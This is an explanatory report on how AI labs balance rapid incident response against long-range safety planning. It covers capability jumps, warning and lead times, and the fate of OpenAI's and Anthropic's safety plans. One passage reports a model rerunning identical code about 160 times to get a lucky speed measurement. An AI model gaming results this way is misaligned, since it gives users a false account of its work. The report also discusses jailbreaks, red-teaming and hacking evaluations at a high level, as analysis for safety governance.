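# Rapid response and long-range planning in the safety governance of AI labs

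## What are the two approaches, and why do they compete?

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each generation of models can do things the last one could not, and some of the new abilities are dangerous, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software or coaching a novice through making a biological weapon. A lab learns what a model can do only by training and testing it. Its safety governance, the rules and routines it uses to decide what protection its models need, therefore has to deal with abilities that do not exist yet.

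An AI lab can approach safety governance in two ways. It can plan ahead by working out which protections it will need, setting target dates months or years off, and publishing the list. It can also train a team to assess and contain the problem within hours or days when a model does something nobody expected. Labs do some of both, but the two approaches compete for the same few experts and differ on how much a lab should promise in advance.

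### From training to release

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that frontier training runs need so many resources that only a few companies attempt them, and that these companies have therefore become the main site of safety work.

A lab first pretrains a model on a vast body of text, then shapes it into a usable assistant in post-training. Along the way, the lab saves and tests copies of the model, called snapshots. Once a snapshot looks ready, the lab's own staff and systems start using it. This stage is internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Customers get the model later, if at all.

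So a dangerous ability is usually in use inside the company before anyone outside has heard of it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, predicts that the most advanced future systems will also be used internally first. Internal use is also less restricted. Kwon and Casper note that labs often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may be able to change the company's code or launch training runs. Regulators learn about this only if the company tells them.

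Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, took this path in early 2026. According to its system card (the document a lab publishes about a model's tests and risks), early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. Staff began using a first version on February 24. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. In April, Anthropic gave it to a small number of partners for defensive work instead of releasing it generally. The model's gains were above the trend Anthropic had seen in earlier models. A rise in abilities larger than the developer expected from earlier models is called a capability jump.

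### Frameworks, thresholds and roadmaps

The basic planning document is the safety framework, a lab's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

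Nine of the twelve frameworks METR examined set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the framework calls for stronger protection. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

Unlike a threshold, which has no date, a safety roadmap lists safety goals with target dates months or years ahead. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets January 1, 2027 as the target date for keeping central records of all the company's critical AI development work and using AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage.

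A system like that takes time to build, which is the reason for having dates. The lead time of a safety measure is the time from decision to working order. The warning time is the time between the first usable sign of a dangerous capability and the moment the lab needs protection against it. If a measure has a lead time of twelve months and the warning time is three, the lab has to start nine months before it sees the first usable sign.

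### If-then commitments

Most frameworks are based on if-then commitments, which fall between planning and responding. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the lab will delay deployment or development if it needs time to implement them.

The piece works through one case. The "if" is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance (say, more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The "then" is that the lab may offer the model only where determined users reliably fail to get such advice, and must store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain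 them. A lab that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. Because tests are imprecise, the lab can leave a buffer and act when the model seems close to having this capability.

If-then commitments are attractive because people can sign them without agreeing on when, or even whether, a capability will arrive. To that extent the lab is waiting for events, as a response team does. But it still has to guess in advance which capability will matter and which protection will work against it. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that if-then commitments only partly avoid the need for prediction.

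The "then" part of an if-then commitment also takes time to prepare. The Carnegie piece suggests that a lab forecast when its models will reach the tripwire and staff its teams to be ready by then, which amounts to a roadmap. A lab that reaches the tripwire without having done that work can only stop or break its commitment. If-then commitments are also poorly suited to some risks. The piece concedes that harms that build up over many small incidents may be too hard to specify in advance. A lab may do better to notice these harms and react.

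### Response capacity and improvisation

Response capacity is the trained people, authority, tools and spare resources that let an organisation assess and contain a surprise quickly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, uses the term similarly, to mean the ability to detect threats, respond and recover. It treats this ability as depending on organisational readiness as much as on technology.

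A rapid impact assessment is a small-scale check, lasting hours to days, of what a new capability changes and whether to go ahead. Anthropic did one just before giving its staff Mythos Preview. The company held the model back from general internal use for 24 hours while a team from several departments ran about a dozen quick checks on it, and research leaders then decided to proceed.

Anthropic had never done this before, and the work was partly improvised. But the team could work that fast only because much of what it needed already existed, including automated tests and a week of real coding requests to replay through the model. Someone also had the authority to keep the model locked until the team had an answer. Anthropic later concluded that it should have rehearsed the tests on an earlier snapshot.

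Response capacity differs from improvisation because the lab prepares in advance instead of relying on whatever is available. It has trained its people, decided who may halt a deployment without asking permission, rehearsed the tests, and kept some staff time and computing power free. The free time and computing power are probably the hardest to defend, since they look like waste in a quiet month.

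There is a little evidence on how much preparation matters. Mengesha and colleagues rated government capabilities against a range of AI crisis scenarios. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that a government could not use the capability in time unless it had prepared. Their pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings of each, and it concerns governments rather than labs, so it supports little more than the general point that preparation matters. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and calls for standard playbooks and exercises.

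### Where the two compete

Rapid response and long-range planning compete first for people. Anthropic's 24-hour team came from alignment (the work of making models behave as intended), interpretability (the study of how they work internally) and security. Alignment and security are also headings on its roadmap. A security engineer who spends a week on an unexpected problem delays their long-term project by a week.

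The two approaches also compete for computing power, since a lab cannot give researchers the machines it is holding for an emergency. Leaders' attention may be scarcer still. Long-range safety work needs cooperation from departments with other priorities, and Anthropic admits in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that such work can be at cross-purposes with immediate commercial priorities. The work stalls unless senior people keep pushing for it, and an emergency draws their attention away.

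The two approaches conflict most over how firmly a lab binds itself. A published plan is useful to outsiders because the lab would find it awkward to drop. A response team is useful because it can do what the situation requires, including things the lab did not foresee when it wrote the plan. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls rigid commitments a double-edged sword because they make it harder for a lab to do the wrong thing later if it foresaw the future correctly, but harder to do the right thing if it did not.

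Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged the company to pause or slow down. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of that policy, describes enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed these thresholds, though he doubts that anyone made an unreasonable call. He is defending his own work, which is a reason for caution about his account. In a smaller case from 2024, Anthropic reported finishing a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. The delay had improved the tests, and the company lengthened the interval to six months.

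Karnofsky grants the obvious objection that a company free to do the right thing is also free to do nothing. Anthropic now describes its roadmap targets as public goals and "not hard commitments". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company will not keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

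Some work serves both approaches, however. Good security for model weights helps against many threats, quite possibly including some nobody has thought of. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a method for working out in advance how a system could cause losses, and proposes that governments use the resulting scenarios for response plans and tabletop exercises. The central records on Anthropic's roadmap would be among the first things an investigator of a strange incident asked for. Response capacity also takes time to build, so a lab can put "train and rehearse a response team by June" on its roadmap.

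### The case for each

The first argument for planning is that if a protection takes longer to build than the warning lasts, even a skilled team cannot produce it in time. Public goals also get departments to cooperate. Karnofsky's example is resistance to jailbreaks, the tricks people use to make a model break its rules. Making Anthropic's models resistant meant fitting filters into live products, handling complaints when the filters blocked innocent requests, ruling on exemptions and bringing outside partners into line, all across teams with different bosses. Karnofsky believes the company would not have managed this without something very like its published policy. Outsiders can also check whether a lab met a dated goal, but they have little way of checking a claim that its people are ready for anything. Finally, a lab may not get to learn from its mistakes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier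 Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that older hazardous industries improved gradually by studying their accidents, and that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global.

One argument for response capacity is that forecasts can be wrong. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet planners did not anticipate the symptomless spread of COVID-19. AI may be harder to forecast than influenza. Goemans and colleagues show that a model can gain abilities after its developer has finished testing it, when someone gives it better tools, more computing time per answer or access to restricted data, and the developer cannot foresee every combination. A practised response team is useful whatever the danger, including dangers the lab did not think of and so could not plan for. Good prevention does not remove the need for such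 a team. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises readers to expect some incidents from frontier AI even with safeguards in place.

The strength of each argument depends on how long the protection takes to build, how much warning the lab gets, and how good its forecasts are, all of which vary from one danger to the next. A lab could consistently want a firm ten-month plan for securing its weights, but only a good response team for whatever its next model does when its own engineers use it.

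### What evidence exists

No published study appears to compare the two approaches directly in AI labs. The closest work is by Mengesha and colleagues, who contrast "predict-then-act" planning with building capabilities that hold up across many possible futures. But they write about governments, and they offer a method with a small pilot without measuring which approach prevents more harm.

The labs' own record is short, and the labs wrote most of it. It consists of frameworks, roadmaps, system cards and accounts of incidents, mostly from 2023 onwards. It doesn't include a comparison of two similar labs, one of which relied on planning and the other on training its staff to respond quickly. People in other fields have studied the problem for much longer. Armed forces have a doctrine of mission command, in which leaders state the purpose and limits of a task and subordinates decide how to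 carry it out. Researchers have studied high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. Crisis management researchers have studied sensemaking, which is how people in a confusing situation work out what is happening while they act. All of this bears on what a lab should do when a model surprises it, but it applies less directly to labs because the crew of a nuclear plant may run the same reactor for decades, while a frontier lab replaces its most dangerous model every few months.

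## How much warning do labs get, and which safety work takes longer than that?

A lab that replaces its best model every few months gets most of its warnings when a new model arrives. Between models it has to extrapolate, which works better for predicting the next model's overall capability than for predicting when a model will first break into a company network unaided. In 2026, labs had a few weeks to a few months of warning about the abilities that worried them most, and sometimes none before they used the models internally. Some of the protections against those abilities take more than a year to build.

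### Smooth trends and sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues gave the problem its name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if small models lacked it and large models had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. In arithmetic, for example, models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply, even though their general skill at predicting text rose smoothly.

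Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. An exact-match test gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they scored the same kind of answers by how far off they were, the improvement was gradual.

A modest gain in reliability can make a model dangerous when it previously failed at almost every attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on simulated attacks, one of which has 32 steps. If a model has the same chance of getting each step right, then at 90 percent per step it completes the whole attack 3 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it succeeds 19 percent of the time, and at 98 percent, 52 percent of the time. Real attacks are less simple, since a model can retry a failed step, but a modest gain in reliability can still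 have this effect.

So a lab can often see partial progress if it scores the steps. But Schaeffer and colleagues rescored existing tests for abilities people already knew about, whereas a lab has to choose the right partial measure before the ability arrives. Most of the harm also depends on completing the whole task, because an attacker who gets through 28 of the 32 steps has not taken over the network.

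Forecasts based on even a good partial measure can get dates wrong. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

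That revision makes a large difference to planning. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete 16-minute tasks. Getting from there to 8-hour tasks takes almost five doublings, which is 39 months at the November rate and 23 at the February one. Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, completed all six of the tasks AISI rates at 8 hours or more, on every attempt. A lab that had used either rate as a forecast would have expected this more than a year too late. The comparison is rough, since six tasks are few and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking at the time. AISI also warns that its curve is not a prediction.

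### The jump to Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. These are some of the results:

| Test | What the model has to do | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2026 | Write proofs for a US high-school mathematics olympiad | 42.3% | 97.6% |
| GraphWalks | Trace links through a very long text | 38.7% | 80.0% |
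| SWE-bench Pro | Fix problems in real software (hard set) | 53.4% | 77.8% |
| CyberGym | Reproduce known security flaws in open-source software | 67% | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix problems in real software (easier set) | 80.8% | 93.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.3% | 94.5% |

The gains are smallest where Opus 4.6 was already close to full marks. A jump for Anthropic is also not always a jump for the field. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already scored 95.2 percent on the olympiad problems, so anyone watching competitors had advance notice of that gain. On SWE-bench Pro, however, GPT-5.4 scored only 57.7 percent.

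The biggest change was in writing exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. Opus 4.6 had written working exploits for Firefox flaws twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then made the task a formal test of 250 trials, with some of the browser's usual defences removed. In this test, Mythos Preview reliably identified the most exploitable flaws and built attacks on them. It could use four different bugs to take control, whereas Opus 4.6 could use one, and only unreliably.

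Anthropic compared the jump with its earlier progress using a capability index adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. A model's score depends on which tests it passes and how hard those tests are for other models, so the index can compare models that never took the same tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests. The company fitted one line to the scores of its earlier models and another to the scores of its recent ones, then divided the recent slope by the earlier one. Recent progress was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as earlier progress, depending on where the company put the break between the two lines.

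That range is wide because few tests were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely and only a handful of models define the trend. But the earlier trend had been steady, and the new model was above it. The trend line had not predicted this jump. Anthropic interviewed its human researchers afterward and traced the gains to particular advances they had made, but it did not know whether the faster pace would last.

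Outside evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of them about writing exploits, and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A lab that had timed its protections to the trend would have been about 7 months late.

Epoch AI is less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations rose to 262 percent above their 2025 baseline in May 2026, but Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and more searching finds more flaws with any model. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited software library, had already run other AI scanners on their code, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it. So defenders had some warning that AI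 could find flaws, but much less that it could exploit them.

Some of the jump also happened between snapshots of the same model. Epoch AI notes that an early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, while the April version was much stronger. If a lab tests an early snapshot and then keeps training, the results may understate what the later model can do.

### When tests run out

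A test gives warning only while scores lie between its floor and its ceiling. If a model's score rises from 40 to 60 percent, the lab can estimate how far away a perfect score is. Once the model reaches 100 percent, the test gives only a lower bound on its ability and can't measure further gains.

Anthropic had reached this point on AI research. It used to give each model a set of research tasks and treat failure as evidence that the model could not yet dangerously speed up AI development. Mythos Preview passed the thresholds for top human performance, as the models just before it had, so the tasks could no longer provide that evidence. Mythos Preview also solved all 35 of the Cybench hacking challenges that Anthropic ran, on each of ten attempts.

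The remaining evidence was mostly trends and opinion. Anthropic asked 18 staff members about the model. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic calls such reports subjective and not necessarily reliable. METR (2026) similarly found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

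The obvious remedy is a harder test. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so members of the public could not simply repeat this.

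Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the test network took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold much longer.

Zero Energy therefore went from too hard to too easy in one generation of models, with no intermediate success rate to warn labs. Pass-or-fail tests tend to do this, for the reason given in the 32-step example. A graded test gives more warning. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the success rate on the company's hard challenges rose from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and that neither model solved any of its "Elite" challenges. Because current models are still below the test's limit, a lab can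 track how quickly new models approach it.

OpenAI got its warning about Astra from its own tests, after the model already existed. Its framework has a "High" threshold for hacking ability and a "Critical" one above it. A model is Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High. Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out Critical, and in early August 2026 it announced a delay to the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

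### Forecasts in 2026

If tests give little notice, a lab could rely on forecasters instead. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published several updates in 2026 that show how stable a careful forecast was.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the forecasters' dates, and they felt somewhat more confident in them.

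Less than three months later, the forecast changed again, and by a lot. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI that a lab would choose over the world's best human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of it before 2029.

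The biggest reason was a study by METR, whose staff had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's recent progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November.

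The METR figure warrants caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up on the capability index is 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone but 1.4 times with all developers included. For planning, though, it hardly matters which number is right. If one report can move the best available forecast by about a year, a lab should not make a two-year safety project depend on that forecast being correct.

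Anthropic's own guess was more accurate, off by only a few months. In May 2026, the company said in its roadmap that it was plausible that AI could dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in early November the company stated in a share-offering document that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for such acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks the company had already met it.

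### How long the warning lasted

The public warning for AI that speeds up AI research lasted roughly seven months. It began with the bend in Anthropic's index in April 2026 and ended with the company's statement that it might imminently reach the threshold. METR dates the faster progress from October 2025, so the warning could have been longer, but an index of finished models can show an acceleration only after the lab has built them.

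For hacking, the warning period was six weeks, from the first internal use of Mythos Preview to its restricted release on April 7. Anthropic could extend it because it decided who got the model and when, and a lab that finds something alarming can always delay release in the same way.

Waiting doesn't reduce every risk, though. Staff were already using Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still learning what it could do, so the warning for internal risks may have been zero or less. A thief could take the model's weights as soon as they existed. One lab's waiting also doesn't stop other labs from advancing, and another lab's model, GPT-5.5, was already solving The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. For hacking, labs can reasonably plan on a couple of months of warning, and a cautious lab would plan on less.

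### How long protection takes

There is little published evidence on lead times. Labs announce when a protection is ready, and sometimes when they hope it will be, but they seldom say when they started work on it. The estimates below therefore rely on target dates and inference.

**Updating a misuse classifier** is probably the quickest. A classifier is a smaller model or program that screens what users ask and what the main model answers. Once a lab has one in its products, updating it to catch a new trick should take days or weeks. Deeper improvements take longer, but they seem to fit within a model generation. In its tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests and Astra refused 91.5 percent. That suggests months of work at most, though OpenAI could build on years of earlier research. A lab with no classifier would take much longer,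 because it would first have to add one to every product.

**Hardening security against states** is much slower. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research institute RAND, sets out five levels of security. The first is enough to stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal gangs and insiders, and the fifth should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable intelligence agencies. Because a thief needs only one weak point, a lab has to find and fix them all, and no single product can do that.

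As of May 2026, Anthropic aimed to finish a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 1, 2027, almost fourteen months later. It had also considered moving its most sensitive work onto isolated networks, but after initial discussions it doubted that this was feasible within one to two years, and it said powerful AI might arrive in that time. These are targets and opinions, and Anthropic has already moved the date of another security goal, so the actual lead times are more likely to be longer than shorter.

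**Building new tests and oversight** falls in between. AISI needed five months for Zero Energy. Anthropic gave itself about eight months, until January 2027, to automate its investigations of attacks that misuse its models.

**Hiring and training staff** for this kind of work might take six months to a year, which is a reasonable guess because no figure has been published. A lab has to find a specialist, wait for them to leave their old job, trust them with sensitive systems and let them practise with colleagues.

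**Basic alignment research** has no lead time in the ordinary sense, because nobody knows what the finished product looks like. Anthropic believes that without further progress its current methods could easily be inadequate for significantly more advanced systems. Even much smaller faults have been hard to fix. When a user asked Mythos Preview to speed up some code, it finished by running about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a lucky measurement. Several people at Anthropic had been working full-time on faults like this for months, and the company did not expect more feedback to resolve them generally.

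AI may shorten the lead times for safety work, but by less than its effect on individual productivity suggests. Anthropic's technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. But the company estimated that this less than doubled the overall pace of research, partly because experiments also need computing power. In safety work, AI can write security software quickly, but twelve departments may still have to adopt it. AI also speeds up the development of dangerous models, so warning times may well shrink along with lead times.

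### When to start before the warning

A simple model shows when it pays to begin early. Suppose a protection has lead time L and warning time W, both in months, so that a lab which waits for the first sign goes unprotected for L − W months. Early work is then worthwhile if:

(chance the protection is needed) × (harm per month unprotected) × (L − W) > cost of starting early

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a protection takes 18 months to build and a lab gets 2 months' warning, so a lab that waits for the warning is exposed for 16 months. There is a 0.3 chance that the lab will need the protection, and if it does, each month without it causes 10 units of harm. Starting early has drawbacks worth 20 units on the same scale. It also avoids an expected 0.3 × 10 × 16 = 48 units of harm, which is more than 20, so the lab should start now. If the protection took less time to build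 than the warning allowed, it would be ready in time anyway, and starting early would avoid no harm.

This table shows the expected saving for other values, with the lead time fixed at 18 months and the harm at 10. Starting early is worthwhile wherever the expected saving is above 20.

| Chance of need | W = 2 | W = 8 | W = 14 | W = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
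| 0.3 | 48 | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 60 | 24 | 0 |

With 2 months of warning, the lab should start the work early if the chance of needing it is above 12.5 percent, even if the danger is unlikely. If the chance is 30 percent, starting early is worthwhile as long as the warning is shorter than about 11 months.

Uncertainty about W strengthens the case for early work. Suppose the warning is equally likely to be 2 months or 34. The average is 18 months, the same as the lead time, but a lab that waits for the warning is exposed for 16 months in the bad case and gains nothing from the extra warning in the good case. Its average exposure is 8 months, and the expected saving from early work is 24, which still exceeds the cost. After the forecast revisions of 2026, a lab that plans on the average warning overlooks this exposure.

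Classifier updates take a few weeks, so a lab that already has a classifier can mostly wait and react. Serious security work takes well over a year, and the lab may get perhaps two months of warning, so it has to start before the warning comes. The lab also has to train a response team in advance, because it needs the team on the first day of a surprise.

The model's most important omission is probably that the lab may prepare for the wrong threat. If the protection has only a 0.4 chance of working against the threat that arrives, the expected saving falls from 48 to 19.2 and the early start is no longer worthwhile. This favours work that is useful against many threats, such as protecting the weights, over a filter for one kind of misuse. It also favours cheap first steps, like a design or a supplier contract, that cut the lead time without committing the lab to the whole project.

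The harm per month is not constant either. A thief needs to steal a model only once, and the harm continues after the lab improves its security. A lab willing to stop using a model until the protection is ready can avoid much of the harm, but it loses revenue and falls behind its competitors.

Whether a lab waits also depends on who bears the harm. If 8 of the 10 units of harm fall on people outside the company, a lab that counts only its own losses will calculate the saving as 0.3 × 2 × 16 = 9.6, and will wait.

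## How have the labs' long-range safety plans fared?

When safety work will take longer than the warning a lab is likely to get, the lab has to start early and keep funding the work while nothing seems wrong. Two frontier labs have published long-range safety plans with dates specific enough to check. OpenAI started its plan in July 2023 and disbanded the team responsible for it ten months later. Anthropic published its roadmap in February 2026 and has met most of the goals due so far, although the largest ones are still open.

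### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured.

The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then run many copies of it on the harder problem of aligning later systems. The lab would first have to be able to trust this automated researcher, so the team studied how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a December 2023 paper, the team imitated this situation with two existing models. A model about as capable as GPT-2 labelled training examples for the much stronger GPT-4. On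 language tasks, GPT-4 ended up close to GPT-3.5's level, well above the weaker model but below what it could do with correct labels.

That was a reasonable start on one part of the problem, but in May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned in the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had become a lower priority than products and that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing about half a dozen people, reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team's share never came close to 20 percent.

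Superalignment is weak evidence against four-year safety plans, because the plan seems to have lost its funding before anyone could test it. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months and, if Fortune's sources are right, never gave it the promised computing power. The technical approach might have failed even with full support.

The promise was also hard to enforce. Twenty percent of the computing power secured by July 2023 is a fixed amount. If a lab's total triples every year, that amount is about 2 percent of the total after two years. OpenAI published no schedule for handing it over and no figures on what the team received, and the only result with a deadline was due in 2027. Outsiders therefore had nothing to check in early 2024, and the shortfall became public only because people left.

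The July 2027 deadline itself still looks fairly well timed, because the AI Futures Project now expects AI to surpass the best human researchers that year.

### From tiers to a roadmap

Anthropic organised its first policy, from September 2023, into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), packages of protections that grew stricter as models became more capable. As GovAI explains, the policy described the protections required for two levels beyond current capabilities, though Anthropic never clearly defined the higher standards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to specify protections only for the next level, dropped its commitment to pause, and added the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

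Anthropic had begun to move away from tiers earlier. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had once promised to define the tests for each next level by the time its models reached the current one. It dropped this commitment in March 2025 because capability thresholds do not fall neatly into levels. For future models, it now prefers to describe the safety argument a developer should be able to make rather than a fixed list of controls, which it considers too rigid.

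Holden Karnofsky, who had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, gives several reasons for it. The main one is that a goal only motivates people who think they can reach it. Resistance to jailbreaks was hard but achievable, and the company achieved it. People generally understood the next tier to require protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that the capabilities calling for this protection would arrive within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without halting development, possibly for years. Staff could either try unlikely solutions that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement did not take effect soon, and the urgency of the earlier work disappeared.

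Karnofsky also thinks the old policy steered security staff towards too narrow a set of measures. They worked hard to limit how fast data can leave the company's network, which makes it slow to copy a model's weights. He considers that a decent bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected many duller improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

Tiered plans also depend on a lab being able to tell when it has crossed a threshold. Anthropic activated its third level of protection in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

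For the roadmap, staff asked who would have to work on each goal, whether those people thought it was doable, and what circumstances would make the company regret promising it.

Anthropic used to base its targets on the protections it thought a danger required, and now bases them on what its departments think they can deliver. The company is more likely to meet the new targets, but meeting them is weaker evidence that it is safe. GovAI points out that security strong enough to stop state-level thieves, the fourth of RAND's five levels, now appears only among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic could therefore complete every item on its roadmap and still fall short of what it says would keep the risk low.

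### What happened to each goal

The current roadmap and an archive page, Anthropic's *Previous goals*, record the following up to late November 2026:

| Goal | Original date | Changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | None | Done March 29; no successor goal |
| Choose and start security "moonshots" | April 1, 2026 | None | Done by April 2; two projects started |
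| Moonshot: isolated research environment, phase 1 | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30 | Broadly done, with little on physical security |
| Moonshot: proof of which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Renamed | Prototype done |
| Policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | None | Counted as done on July 8 |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Reworded July 10 | Partly done; retired October 19 |
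| Automated red-teaming | January 1, 2027 | None | Done October 6 |
| Automated investigation of attacks | January 1, 2027 | None | Open |
| "Eyes on everything" (central records of AI development) | January 1, 2027 | None | Open |
| "Leveling up" security across the company | July 1, 2027 | Two areas added in October | Open |
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | December 15, 2026 | New in October | Open |
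| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | New in October | Open |

Anthropic has closed seven goals. It met five early or within about a week of the original date, finished one four and a half months late, and retired one that was partly done. This record looks good, but two of those first five goals were to produce documents and another was to decide what to work on.

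The strongest result is in red-teaming, which means attacking your own defences to find weaknesses. Anthropic had been running a bug bounty in which hundreds of outsiders looked for jailbreaks. It wanted an internal method that did at least as well as all of them combined, but was only moderately confident of succeeding because this was a research problem. It built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran from April to September 2026, using 8 bounty questions on each of 3 generations of the classifiers that guard against biological weapons misuse. In those 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human entry 23 times and matched it once. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

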